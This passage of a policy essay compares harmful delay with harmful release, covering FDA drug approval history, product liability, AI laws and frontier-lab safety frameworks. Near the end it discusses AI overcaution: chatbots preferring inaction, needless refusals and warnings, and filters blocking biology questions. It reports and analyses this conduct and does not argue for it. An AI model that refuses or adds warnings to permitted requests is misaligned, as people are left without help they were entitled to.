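Competition law punishes delay more directly when companies agree to it. Evans mentioned deals in which the owner of a drug patent pays a rival to keep a cheaper copy off the market, and US regulators have challenged such deals in court. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment for reducing exhaust pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology.

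The same law could apply to AI developers that agree to delay for good reasons. If two companies promised each other not to release their next models until both had finished a year of safety tests, customers or regulators might accuse them of restricting competition. The companies would answer that they were protecting the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

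## What drug regulation shows about the two errors

Gilead held back its own drug, but critics more often blame the FDA for delays. Researchers have spent more than fifty years trying to measure the harm the agency does when it mistakenly approves dangerous drugs and when it mistakenly holds back useful ones.

### Careers and nonevents

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, described the pressures on its officials in *Drug Kingpin*, a 2010 book review in Issues in Science and Technology. An official who approves a harmful drug faces reporters, patient groups and congressional investigators, and the mistake can be "a career killer", while delaying a good drug is usually "a nonevent". Miller concluded that officials make decisions defensively and tend to stall whenever a product makes them uneasy. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he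 couldn't find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

The FDA's most famous decision was to delay approving thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Doctors then discovered that the drug damages fetuses. It injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

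Miller's account fits the drug-approval experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, in which people who had to answer for their decision avoided approving risky new drugs. But he is a long-standing critic of the FDA, and he offers recollections rather than measurements. Some of his examples also suggest that political pressure influenced the agency. He reports that the FDA approved a dubious female condom after the health secretary made clear that delay was unacceptable, and that officials looked for reasons to reject a hormone for dairy cows because the vice president disliked it.

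Generic drugs are even harder to fit into his account. Mulligan (2021) notes in *Peltzman Revisited* that by 2015 the median wait for a generic's approval was 42 months, although the law calls for a decision within 180 days. Generics are copies of medicines that patients have already taken for years, so fear of approving a drug with unknown dangers can hardly explain most of that wait. The FDA blamed a shortage of reviewers.

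### What the 1962 law did to new drugs

The thalidomide disaster helped persuade Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company had to show that its drug was safe, and the drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. The new law also required evidence that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and effectively ended automatic approval. An official who did nothing now kept a drug off the market instead of letting it through. If people judge inaction more leniently than action, this change gave officials a new reason to prefer delay.

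In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how that number varied with demand for medicines, then predicted how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. He predicted about 41 a year, but the actual number was about 16.

The harm from losing 25 drugs a year depends on how many of them would have worked. Peltzman looked at ratings by hospitals, state welfare programmes and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law. According to Mulligan's summary, Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions, even after allowing for the useless drugs it kept off the market.

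His method attributes the entire gap between prediction and reality to the law. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that other things had also changed. Researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Better laboratory science had made safety testing more thorough and more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors, and the economist Stanley Lebergott argued that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

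To separate the law's effect from these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and had seen thalidomide's effects more closely, but Britain didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. From this and more detailed estimates, the researchers concluded that American regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They deliberately attributed all of Britain's decline to causes other than regulation, so the true effect may have been larger.

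The British comparison is strong evidence that the law reduced innovation, though by less than Peltzman thought. It is less certain that patients were worse off, because that depends on which drugs they had to go without. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Britain severely restricted practolol in 1975 because it was damaging some patients' eyes. That made it a bad example for critics of the law, but other drugs of the same type did turn out to save lives after heart attacks, so American patients probably lost something by waiting.

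It is also unclear how many disasters the law prevented. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* cites two drug researchers who thought the 1962 rules wouldn't have kept thalidomide off the market, because the usual animal tests would have missed the danger. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes much of this regulation, but Kelsey did stop the drug under the old law.

### An agency with a name to protect

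The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the FDA's behaviour differently. In *Reputation and Power*, he argues that the agency's reputation is the main source of its power but also limits how it can use that power. Companies obey and Congress holds back partly because the public trusts the FDA. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that people believe the agency has kept them safe and generally "gets it right".

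According to Miller's review, the FDA wants a reputation for reaching the right decisions, having the expertise to do so, following proper procedures and showing compassion to those affected. A harmful approval badly damages its reputation for reaching the right decisions. It is also hard to undo discreetly, because withdrawing a drug draws attention to the mistake, whereas the agency can end a delay at any time by approving the drug. So Carpenter, like Miller, would expect some caution. But making sick people wait can also hurt the agency's reputation for competence and compassion, if anyone notices the wait.

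Miller's account therefore implies that the FDA will stall whenever it is unsure, while Carpenter's implies that it will move faster when patients are organised and the press is interested. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA did review drugs faster when the disease received more media coverage and had wealthier patient groups. Leaver's regulators, who feared complaints from electricity companies, responded to pressure in much the same way.

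### When the people waiting had names

AIDS patients were the kind of audience Carpenter describes. Most were young, expected to die within a few years, and knew the names of the drugs that companies were testing. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters organised by the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. The artist David Wojnarowicz, who died of AIDS in 1992, wore a jacket asking friends to leave his body on the FDA's steps if the disease killed him. People harmed by a delay are usually known only as a statistic, but these patients were protesting outside the FDA and blaming its officials by name.

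Later that month the FDA issued a rule allowing it to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after mid-stage trials, and to accept greater risks when patients had no good alternative. Officials had begun work on the rule before the protest, so ACT UP was not solely responsible for it. In 1989 the government also backed a form of restricted access called the parallel track, which gave the experimental drug ddI to thousands of patients who couldn't join a trial, while the trials continued. From 1992, the FDA could approve a drug because it improved a laboratory measure, such as a count of immune cells, if the company ran further trials to confirm that patients benefited.

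Some activists later decided that the FDA was approving AIDS drugs too quickly. It had approved the first one, AZT, in 1987, but a large European trial found in 1993 that giving AZT to infected people before they had symptoms didn't help them live longer. The next year the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush approval of a new drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995. It belonged to a class of drugs that, combined with older ones, helped cut American AIDS deaths by more than half within two years. But patients also needed the evidence the Treatment Action Group was asking for, on whether and how to use the drug.

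This history shows that people will blame a regulator for delay when they can see who is suffering from it. But the patients had other advantages besides being identifiable. Many had money, education and contacts in the press, and they lived close enough together to organise. People with an undiagnosed illness can't use such advantages, because they don't know they are waiting for anything.

### How strict the test should be

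The activists wanted approval standards to depend on how deadly a disease was. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how much difference this should make. By convention, a trial counts as a success only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing so well by luck. Isakov and colleagues looked for the limit that would harm patients least overall. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual limit, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than usual.

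The reasoning depends on a loss function, a formula that scores the harm from each mistake. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the work, scored both harms from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which scored 0.07 per patient whatever the disease. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the disease's severity by adding the year's deaths to the health that surviving patients lost through disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

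If the drug is as likely to work as not, the average loss per patient after the trial is

½ × 0.07 × (chance of approving a useless drug) + ½ × severity × (chance of rejecting a good one)

A stricter test reduces the chance of approving an ineffective drug and increases the chance of rejecting an effective one. The table applies the formula to a pancreatic cancer trial with 1,027 patients in each group, the size that the 2015 version recommends.

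| | Usual limit | Best limit for pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Chance of rejecting a good drug | 19% | 1.2% |
| Loss from useless drugs, per 1,000 patients | 1 | 10 |
| Loss from rejected drugs, per 1,000 patients | 68 | 4 |
| Total | 69 | 14 |

Losses are measured in units equivalent to one death. The looser limit lets through eleven times as many useless drugs but reduces the total loss by about 80%, because wrongly rejecting a drug causes ten times the loss of wrongly approving one. For prostate cancer, the side effects are worse than the average burden of the disease, so the test should be stricter.

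This is the earlier release rule in a different form. For a pancreatic cancer drug with a benefit of 0.71 and a harm of 0.07, the FDA should approve the drug unless, given the evidence, it is more than 91% likely to be useless (0.71/0.78). For prostate cancer the threshold is 42% (0.05/0.12).

The loss function also includes the harm caused by the trial itself. A larger trial gives a more reliable answer, but more patients take a useless drug or wait longer for a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each extra patient per group adds 0.004% of the harm of rejecting a good drug. For a common and deadly disease, the harm from waiting grows quickly, so their best trial is shorter as well as less strict.

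Both results are sensitive to the assumptions. The formula counts the harm of rejecting a good drug as the entire burden of the disease, as though the drug would have cured everyone, but the trial is designed to detect quite a small improvement. If a good pancreatic cancer drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the two mistakes would do about equal harm, and the best limit in a trial of this size would be about 8%, which is still looser than 2.5% but by much less. The comparison also leaves out other ways the FDA is already lenient about deadly diseases, such as approving some cancer drugs after trials with no comparison group.

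The calculation is still better evidence than general complaints about a timid agency. Montazerhodjat and Lo call such complaints "uninformed and vacuous" when they ignore the burden of disease. A single limit for every disease will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, even if nobody at the FDA fears blame. The calculated limit for HIV is 2.77%, close to the usual limit, but only because the figures are from 2010, when treatment had brought the disease's severity down to 0.10. In 1988 the right limit would have been far looser, as the protesters claimed.

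### Approvals against the clock

Congress addressed delay more directly in 1992 with a law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. It later promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law forces the FDA to meet these targets, but Congress has to renew the fees regularly, so missing the targets could cost the agency money.

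In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to cause serious safety problems later. They counted drugs that the FDA had withdrawn or given a "black box", its strongest safety warning. These made up 14% of the drugs approved close to a deadline and 3% of the others.

The FDA couldn't reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter checked his data and published a 151-page reply. He admitted missing four or five black box warnings but accused the FDA of missing many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline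 and 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings matter a lot. The two sides also seem to have defined "near the deadline" differently, since only 28% of Carpenter's drugs met his definition.

A bigger difficulty is that reviewers probably take longest over the most worrying applications. Those applications would reach the deadline more often, and the drugs would cause more harm later, even if nobody rushed. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, criticised a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and others for leaving out obvious factors of this kind and for errors in its data. The evidence is consistent with deadlines causing some bad approvals, but doesn't establish how many.

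Even if the deadlines did some harm, they might have been worthwhile. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimated that faster review under the 1992 law was worth a combined $18 billion to $31 billion to companies and patients. Mulligan describes later work by some of the same researchers as finding minimal harm to safety. The economists added up gains across all drugs, while Carpenter looked for the harm done by a few, so both could be right. Carpenter also pointed to a problem that an average doesn't reveal: a deadline gives an official who is still unsure a reason to approve now, just as fear of blame gives her a reason to wait.

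Mulligan describes another harm of delay, which does not appear in the FDA's own records. While people waited for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, some took unproven and possibly harmful remedies that the FDA had no power to stop. A regulator that compares a new drug with no treatment will underestimate the harm of delay when people take such remedies while they wait.

### Lawsuits over implants

Economists have also studied how companies respond to sudden changes in liability rules. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, looked at medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, a company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients instead sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had much more money. Suppliers also faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants at about the same time, and large chemical companies began refusing to sell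 materials to makers of any kind of implant.

These suppliers were extreme cases of the exposed developer, because implants were a tiny part of their sales but one failed product could bring them thousands of claims. After 1990, other people's patents for implants dropped by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices, while patents for the plastics didn't fall. Galasso and Luo found this drop even after leaving out jaw and breast implants. American implant makers also lost ground to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere.

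Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers from these lawsuits as long as they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patents recovered gradually, beginning four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present the recovery only as an illustration. It is weaker evidence than the fall because much else could have changed in the meantime. They estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices might have caused.

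Liability can also encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo point out that the two earlier large studies, one of them their own, found that more liability went with more research and more patents, partly because companies invested in safer designs. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over a type of device led to fewer new products of that type but also seemed to push companies towards safer ones. The implant case was unusual because the companies facing the lawsuits could leave the market at almost no cost to themselves, so it does not show that liability generally discourages innovation.

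In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) examined what happens when lawsuits replace approval. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. When it moved devices such as soft contact lenses from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications rose by between 140% and 315% relative to similar devices. Serious injuries and malfunctions didn't rise significantly. When it moved simpler devices, such as ventilator tubing, from the middle class to the lowest, serious incidents fell.

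Rogers attributes the fall partly to liability. Makers of devices in the middle risk class could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had met the FDA's requirements, and they lost that defence when the requirements were removed. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, as one would expect if small ones can escape large claims through bankruptcy. Rogers also found that easing review worked best for mature products whose faults engineers already understood. The reassuring result for the riskier devices is less certain. *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, by Fiedler, described the safety estimates in an earlier version as mixed and somewhat noisy.

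### A fund for vaccine injuries

Vaccine makers nearly left the market in the 1980s. A 1982 television documentary blamed the whooping cough vaccine for brain damage, and hundreds of families sued. For a time in 1984 and 1985, only one company was distributing the vaccine nationwide, and health officials told doctors to postpone some booster doses. Some of the blame was probably mistaken. In 2006 researchers tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been attributed to the vaccine and found that 11 had a genetic mutation that causes severe epilepsy.

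In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation fund for vaccine injuries, which began hearing claims in 1988. A family doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or the company careless. An official table lists recognised injuries, and if one appears within a set time after vaccination, the fund normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 but doesn't cap payments for medical care. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they can't sue over a vaccine's design at all.

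A tax on each dose pays for the fund, so everyone who gets vaccinated helps compensate the few who are injured. In the release model, the victims still receive money, but the manufacturer's share of the harm falls closer to its modest share of the benefit. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein of three policies that encouraged the use of existing vaccines, including this fund. Clinical trials of new vaccines rose about 2.5-fold. The other two policies increased demand by recommending or paying for vaccinations, so the fund's own contribution is hard to isolate.

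The fund does little to reward safety. Since 1997, the tax has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, and a company that halves the risk of injury pays the same as before. FDA approval and later monitoring have to provide the pressure for safety that lawsuits otherwise would. Anyone proposing a similar shield or a legal safe harbour for AI developers would need to explain what would take the FDA's place.

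### From drugs to AI models

Implants may be the closest parallel to AI. Galasso and Luo name AI as another field where large suppliers of a general-purpose input serve many small, risky start-ups. A developer whose language model powers thousands of products earns little from a start-up that uses it to give medical advice, but could be the only company worth suing if the advice kills someone. The developer may therefore ban medical uses and stay profitable without them, as the chemical companies did with implants.

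The FDA's own record is harder to apply to AI developers. FDA officials collect no revenue from approving a drug, so if Miller is right about blame, they have almost no reward to offset it. AI developers decide whether to release their own models and earn money from them. Evidence that the FDA is too cautious about some drugs therefore isn't evidence that developers are too cautious about their models, and they may well not be cautious enough.

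Most AI models also never pass through an approval stage. The FDA reviews AI sold as a medical device and has authorised more than a thousand such products, but a general chatbot that answers medical questions usually reaches the public without the agency's permission. If a company delays releasing such a chatbot, there is no application date from which to measure the delay and no public file showing who was responsible. Peltzman could count the drugs that reached the market each year before and after 1962. Nobody has a comparable count of useful models that companies finished and didn't release.

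A drug also stays the same molecule after its trial, but a developer may change an AI model every month, so a two-year trial would produce results for a version that nobody uses any more. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices by letting a manufacturer describe in advance how it will update its software and test each update, and then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan works for a program that reads one kind of scan, but it would be much harder to write for a model whose next version may have abilities that its developer didn't predict.

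When the FDA approves a bad cancer drug, nearly all the harm falls on the patients who take it, who are also the people who stood to gain. A faulty or misused AI model can also injure people who never use it. About 23,000 Americans had pancreatic cancer in the 2010 figures, and on that basis the loss function justified approving a drug unless it was more than 91% likely to be useless. Suppose an AI tool offered those patients the same benefit, but a harmful version would also kill one in every 10,000 of 330 million Americans. Although the patients would be just as ill, those 33,000 additional deaths would lower the highest acceptable risk from 91% to about 32%.

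## What AI laws and company safety policies penalise

The main AI laws, in California, New York and the EU, make developers assess the worst risks, publish what they find and report accidents. They don't require a regulator to approve a general-purpose AI model before release. The largest developers have also written safety frameworks, policies that set out which test results require which safeguards before training or release can continue. These laws and policies cover harmful releases in detail but hardly mention harmful delays.

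### Three laws and their penalties

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

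Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million for each missing document, false statement, unreported incident or breach of the developer's own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026. She had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100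 deaths. The final law drops that ban. Like California's law, it relies on publication and reporting, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce any large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

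| Law | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |

New York's penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In 2025 OpenAI took in $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. The largest possible European fine, based on that year's revenue, would be about $390 million.

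SB 53 wouldn't cover the hidden fault in the imaginary medical model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The faulty medical model injures 1,000 people, but through bad advice in separate conversations. The injured patients would have to rely on the lawsuits described earlier.

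A developer can release a dangerous model without breaking SB 53 if it publishes accurate reports and follows its own framework. Because the state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, the developer has a reason to promise less in it.

### Looking for a penalty on delay

None of the three laws fines developers for holding back a useful model or requires them to weigh the benefits of releasing a general-purpose model against the risks. SB 53's opening findings include a non-binding recommendation that AI policy balance the technology's benefits against its risks.

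A few provisions do limit excessive caution. SB 53 doesn't count the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from sources other than AI models. This resembles the release rule, which counts only the harm that a release adds. In Europe, national authorities can let a company put a high-risk system into use before it has passed its checks for exceptional reasons, such as protecting people's lives or health. That could shorten a harmful delay, but the company doesn't have to apply, and the authorities can refuse.

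California's SB 1047 would have gone slightly further. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but also to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought it could hold back useful innovation. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that its successor, SB 53, is milder.

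New York dropped the ban in its original bill. Under that ban, a developer might also have been able to argue that its model's benefits justified the risk, if courts had used Learned Hand's test to decide which risks were unreasonable.

A developer that keeps a model private still has some duties. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. But it has to publish a report on a model only when it releases that model, so the public may never learn that a shelved model exists.

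### Proposals to limit liability

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it meets certain conditions. Texas has a narrow one in its AI law, which has been in force since January 2026 and bans a few uses, such as deliberately encouraging self-harm. A company can defend itself against state penalties if it discovered the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while following a recognised federal risk standard. This reduces the legal risk to a company of recording the problems it finds, but it doesn't stop injured people from suing under other laws.

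Other proposals would protect developers from the injured:

- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor uses its model, if the developer publishes details of how the model works and what it can't do. It wouldn't protect reckless developers. If a doctor relied on the medical model, patients could still sue the doctor. If patients used it directly, the developer would have no protection.
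- An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. The developer must have published its safety plans and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.
- California's SB 813 originally offered developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described the version that passed the legislature as a way to designate qualified assessors, and mentioned no protection from lawsuits.

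The Illinois bill would shield developers from the claims they are least able to pay, so it could make them even less careful about catastrophes. The RISE Act is easier to defend because a doctor can still check the model's advice, and patients can still sue the doctor.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, deals with regulation rather than lawsuits. Companies could apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules by arguing that their product's benefits outweighed its risks. If an agency didn't answer in time, it would be treated as having no objection, much as a drug could go on sale before 1962 if the FDA didn't respond. Of all these proposals, it comes closest to giving officials a reason to avoid delay.

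Federal pre-emption would replace or block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and Congress still hadn't passed a national framework when Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September 2026.

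Lehane wanted mandatory national safety rules and backed state laws in the meantime, including some bills that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed. Federal pre-emption would barely change release decisions if it removed only the fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would matter much more if it also blocked state injury claims, because those can cost a developer far more than the fines.

### If a rival releases first

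OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, for example, needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 because its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level.

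Under the framework, OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Suppose two companies each have a model with a 25% risk of being harmful. Using the earlier figures, the first release is worth −25 units to the public on average. The second adds only 30 units of benefit if the model is good and 40 units of harm if it isn't, so it is worth 22.5 − 10 = 12.5 units on average. Either company could therefore defend releasing second. But if each expects the other to release anyway, both will release, and the public will be 12.5 units worse off on average than if neither had.

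Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported strong criticism of the clause. Max Tegmark, who runs a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, took the clause as proof that competition governs the company's decisions more than safety does. Their fear is reasonable, but the clause can't start a race by itself. If every developer followed it, none could be the first to relax its safeguards, and two companies can't each have stronger safeguards than the other. But the clause does let the most reckless developer determine how far the others may relax theirs.

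The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It warns that safeguards protect society only if other companies adopt similar ones, and leaves open whether Google's adoption will depend on whether others do the same. If a model proves too dangerous for the available safeguards, Google "may" hold back its release or further development. When Google DeepMind announced the first version in 2024, it acknowledged that safeguards could slow innovation and reduce access, and said it aimed to weigh the benefits against the risks.

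### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, listed the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. The policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry.

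Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time a laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the best-equipped government hackers.

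The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Such a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI research would be automated enough to roughly double the speed of AI progress.

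1. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it is far ahead.
2. If every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to pause if rivals are close behind with weak safeguards, which is the situation its policy rewrite was meant for. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and says in its policy updates that it remains free to do so.

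Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The old policy already had an exception, since a footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy commits Anthropic to delay only in exceptional cases.

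Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would achieve less than a pause by everyone. But that argument also suits any company that would lose revenue by pausing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the argument or the revenue decided the matter.

Anthropic's new policy has the clearest requirement to consider benefits, because the company must explain in regular risk reports whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, requires only an explanation of why a model's risks are acceptable. Both companies have sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because they couldn't rule it out, and added safeguards as a result. Those safeguards burden users unnecessarily if the model was harmless.

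### The cost of a refusal

Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to train Claude. The constitution states that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful. Its examples of excessive caution include refusing because of an unlikely harm, adding needless warnings and assuming bad intentions on little evidence.

The constitution in effect applies the release rule to each answer. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group. Suppose an answer about drug doses gives each honest user 1 unit of benefit, and each person who misuses it does 400 units of harm. Answering then does more good than harm on average if fewer than about one in 400 people would misuse it. For instructions that could help someone kill a million people, even one misuse in a million would be too many.

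Claude's constitution treats acts and omissions differently. It forbids a few things absolutely, such as helping to make biological weapons, but it doesn't oblige Claude to do everything possible to stop other people from making them. Claude can therefore obey all of these bans at once by refusing, although the constitution warns that refusing has its own downsides. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for harm it does directly than for harm that somebody else freely chooses to do with its help. Much of this resembles the distinction that Foot and Quinn draw between doing harm and allowing it.

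Training of this kind might reduce the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in earlier chatbots. It can't prevent a separate filter from blocking an answer the model would have given, as Fable 5's filters did with questions about biology. It also applies only to what Claude does, and Anthropic hasn't committed to assessing what is lost each time it withholds a whole model.

### Who can stop a release and who can object to a delay

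Both companies leave the final decision to executives, but their policies give other people some power over it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else has a say over going ahead? | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
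| What must the company explain in public? | Its reasons for each major release | Whether its models' benefits justify their risks, every three to six months |
| Who can formally object to a delay? | Nobody, though the board can reverse any decision | Nobody |
| Must the company explain a delay in public? | No | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who help choose Anthropic's board. The need for its approval makes "our rivals are just as dangerous" a harder argument for Anthropic to use than an ordinary claim that a model is safe. At Google, internal councils review the plan for a model that reaches a warning threshold.

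OpenAI's framework has some protection against needless delay. Its safety group should recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible, and executives can decide without the group, so it can't "filibuster" a release. But the same provision lets executives ignore a group whose members they appoint, which is a serious drawback at a company under commercial pressure.

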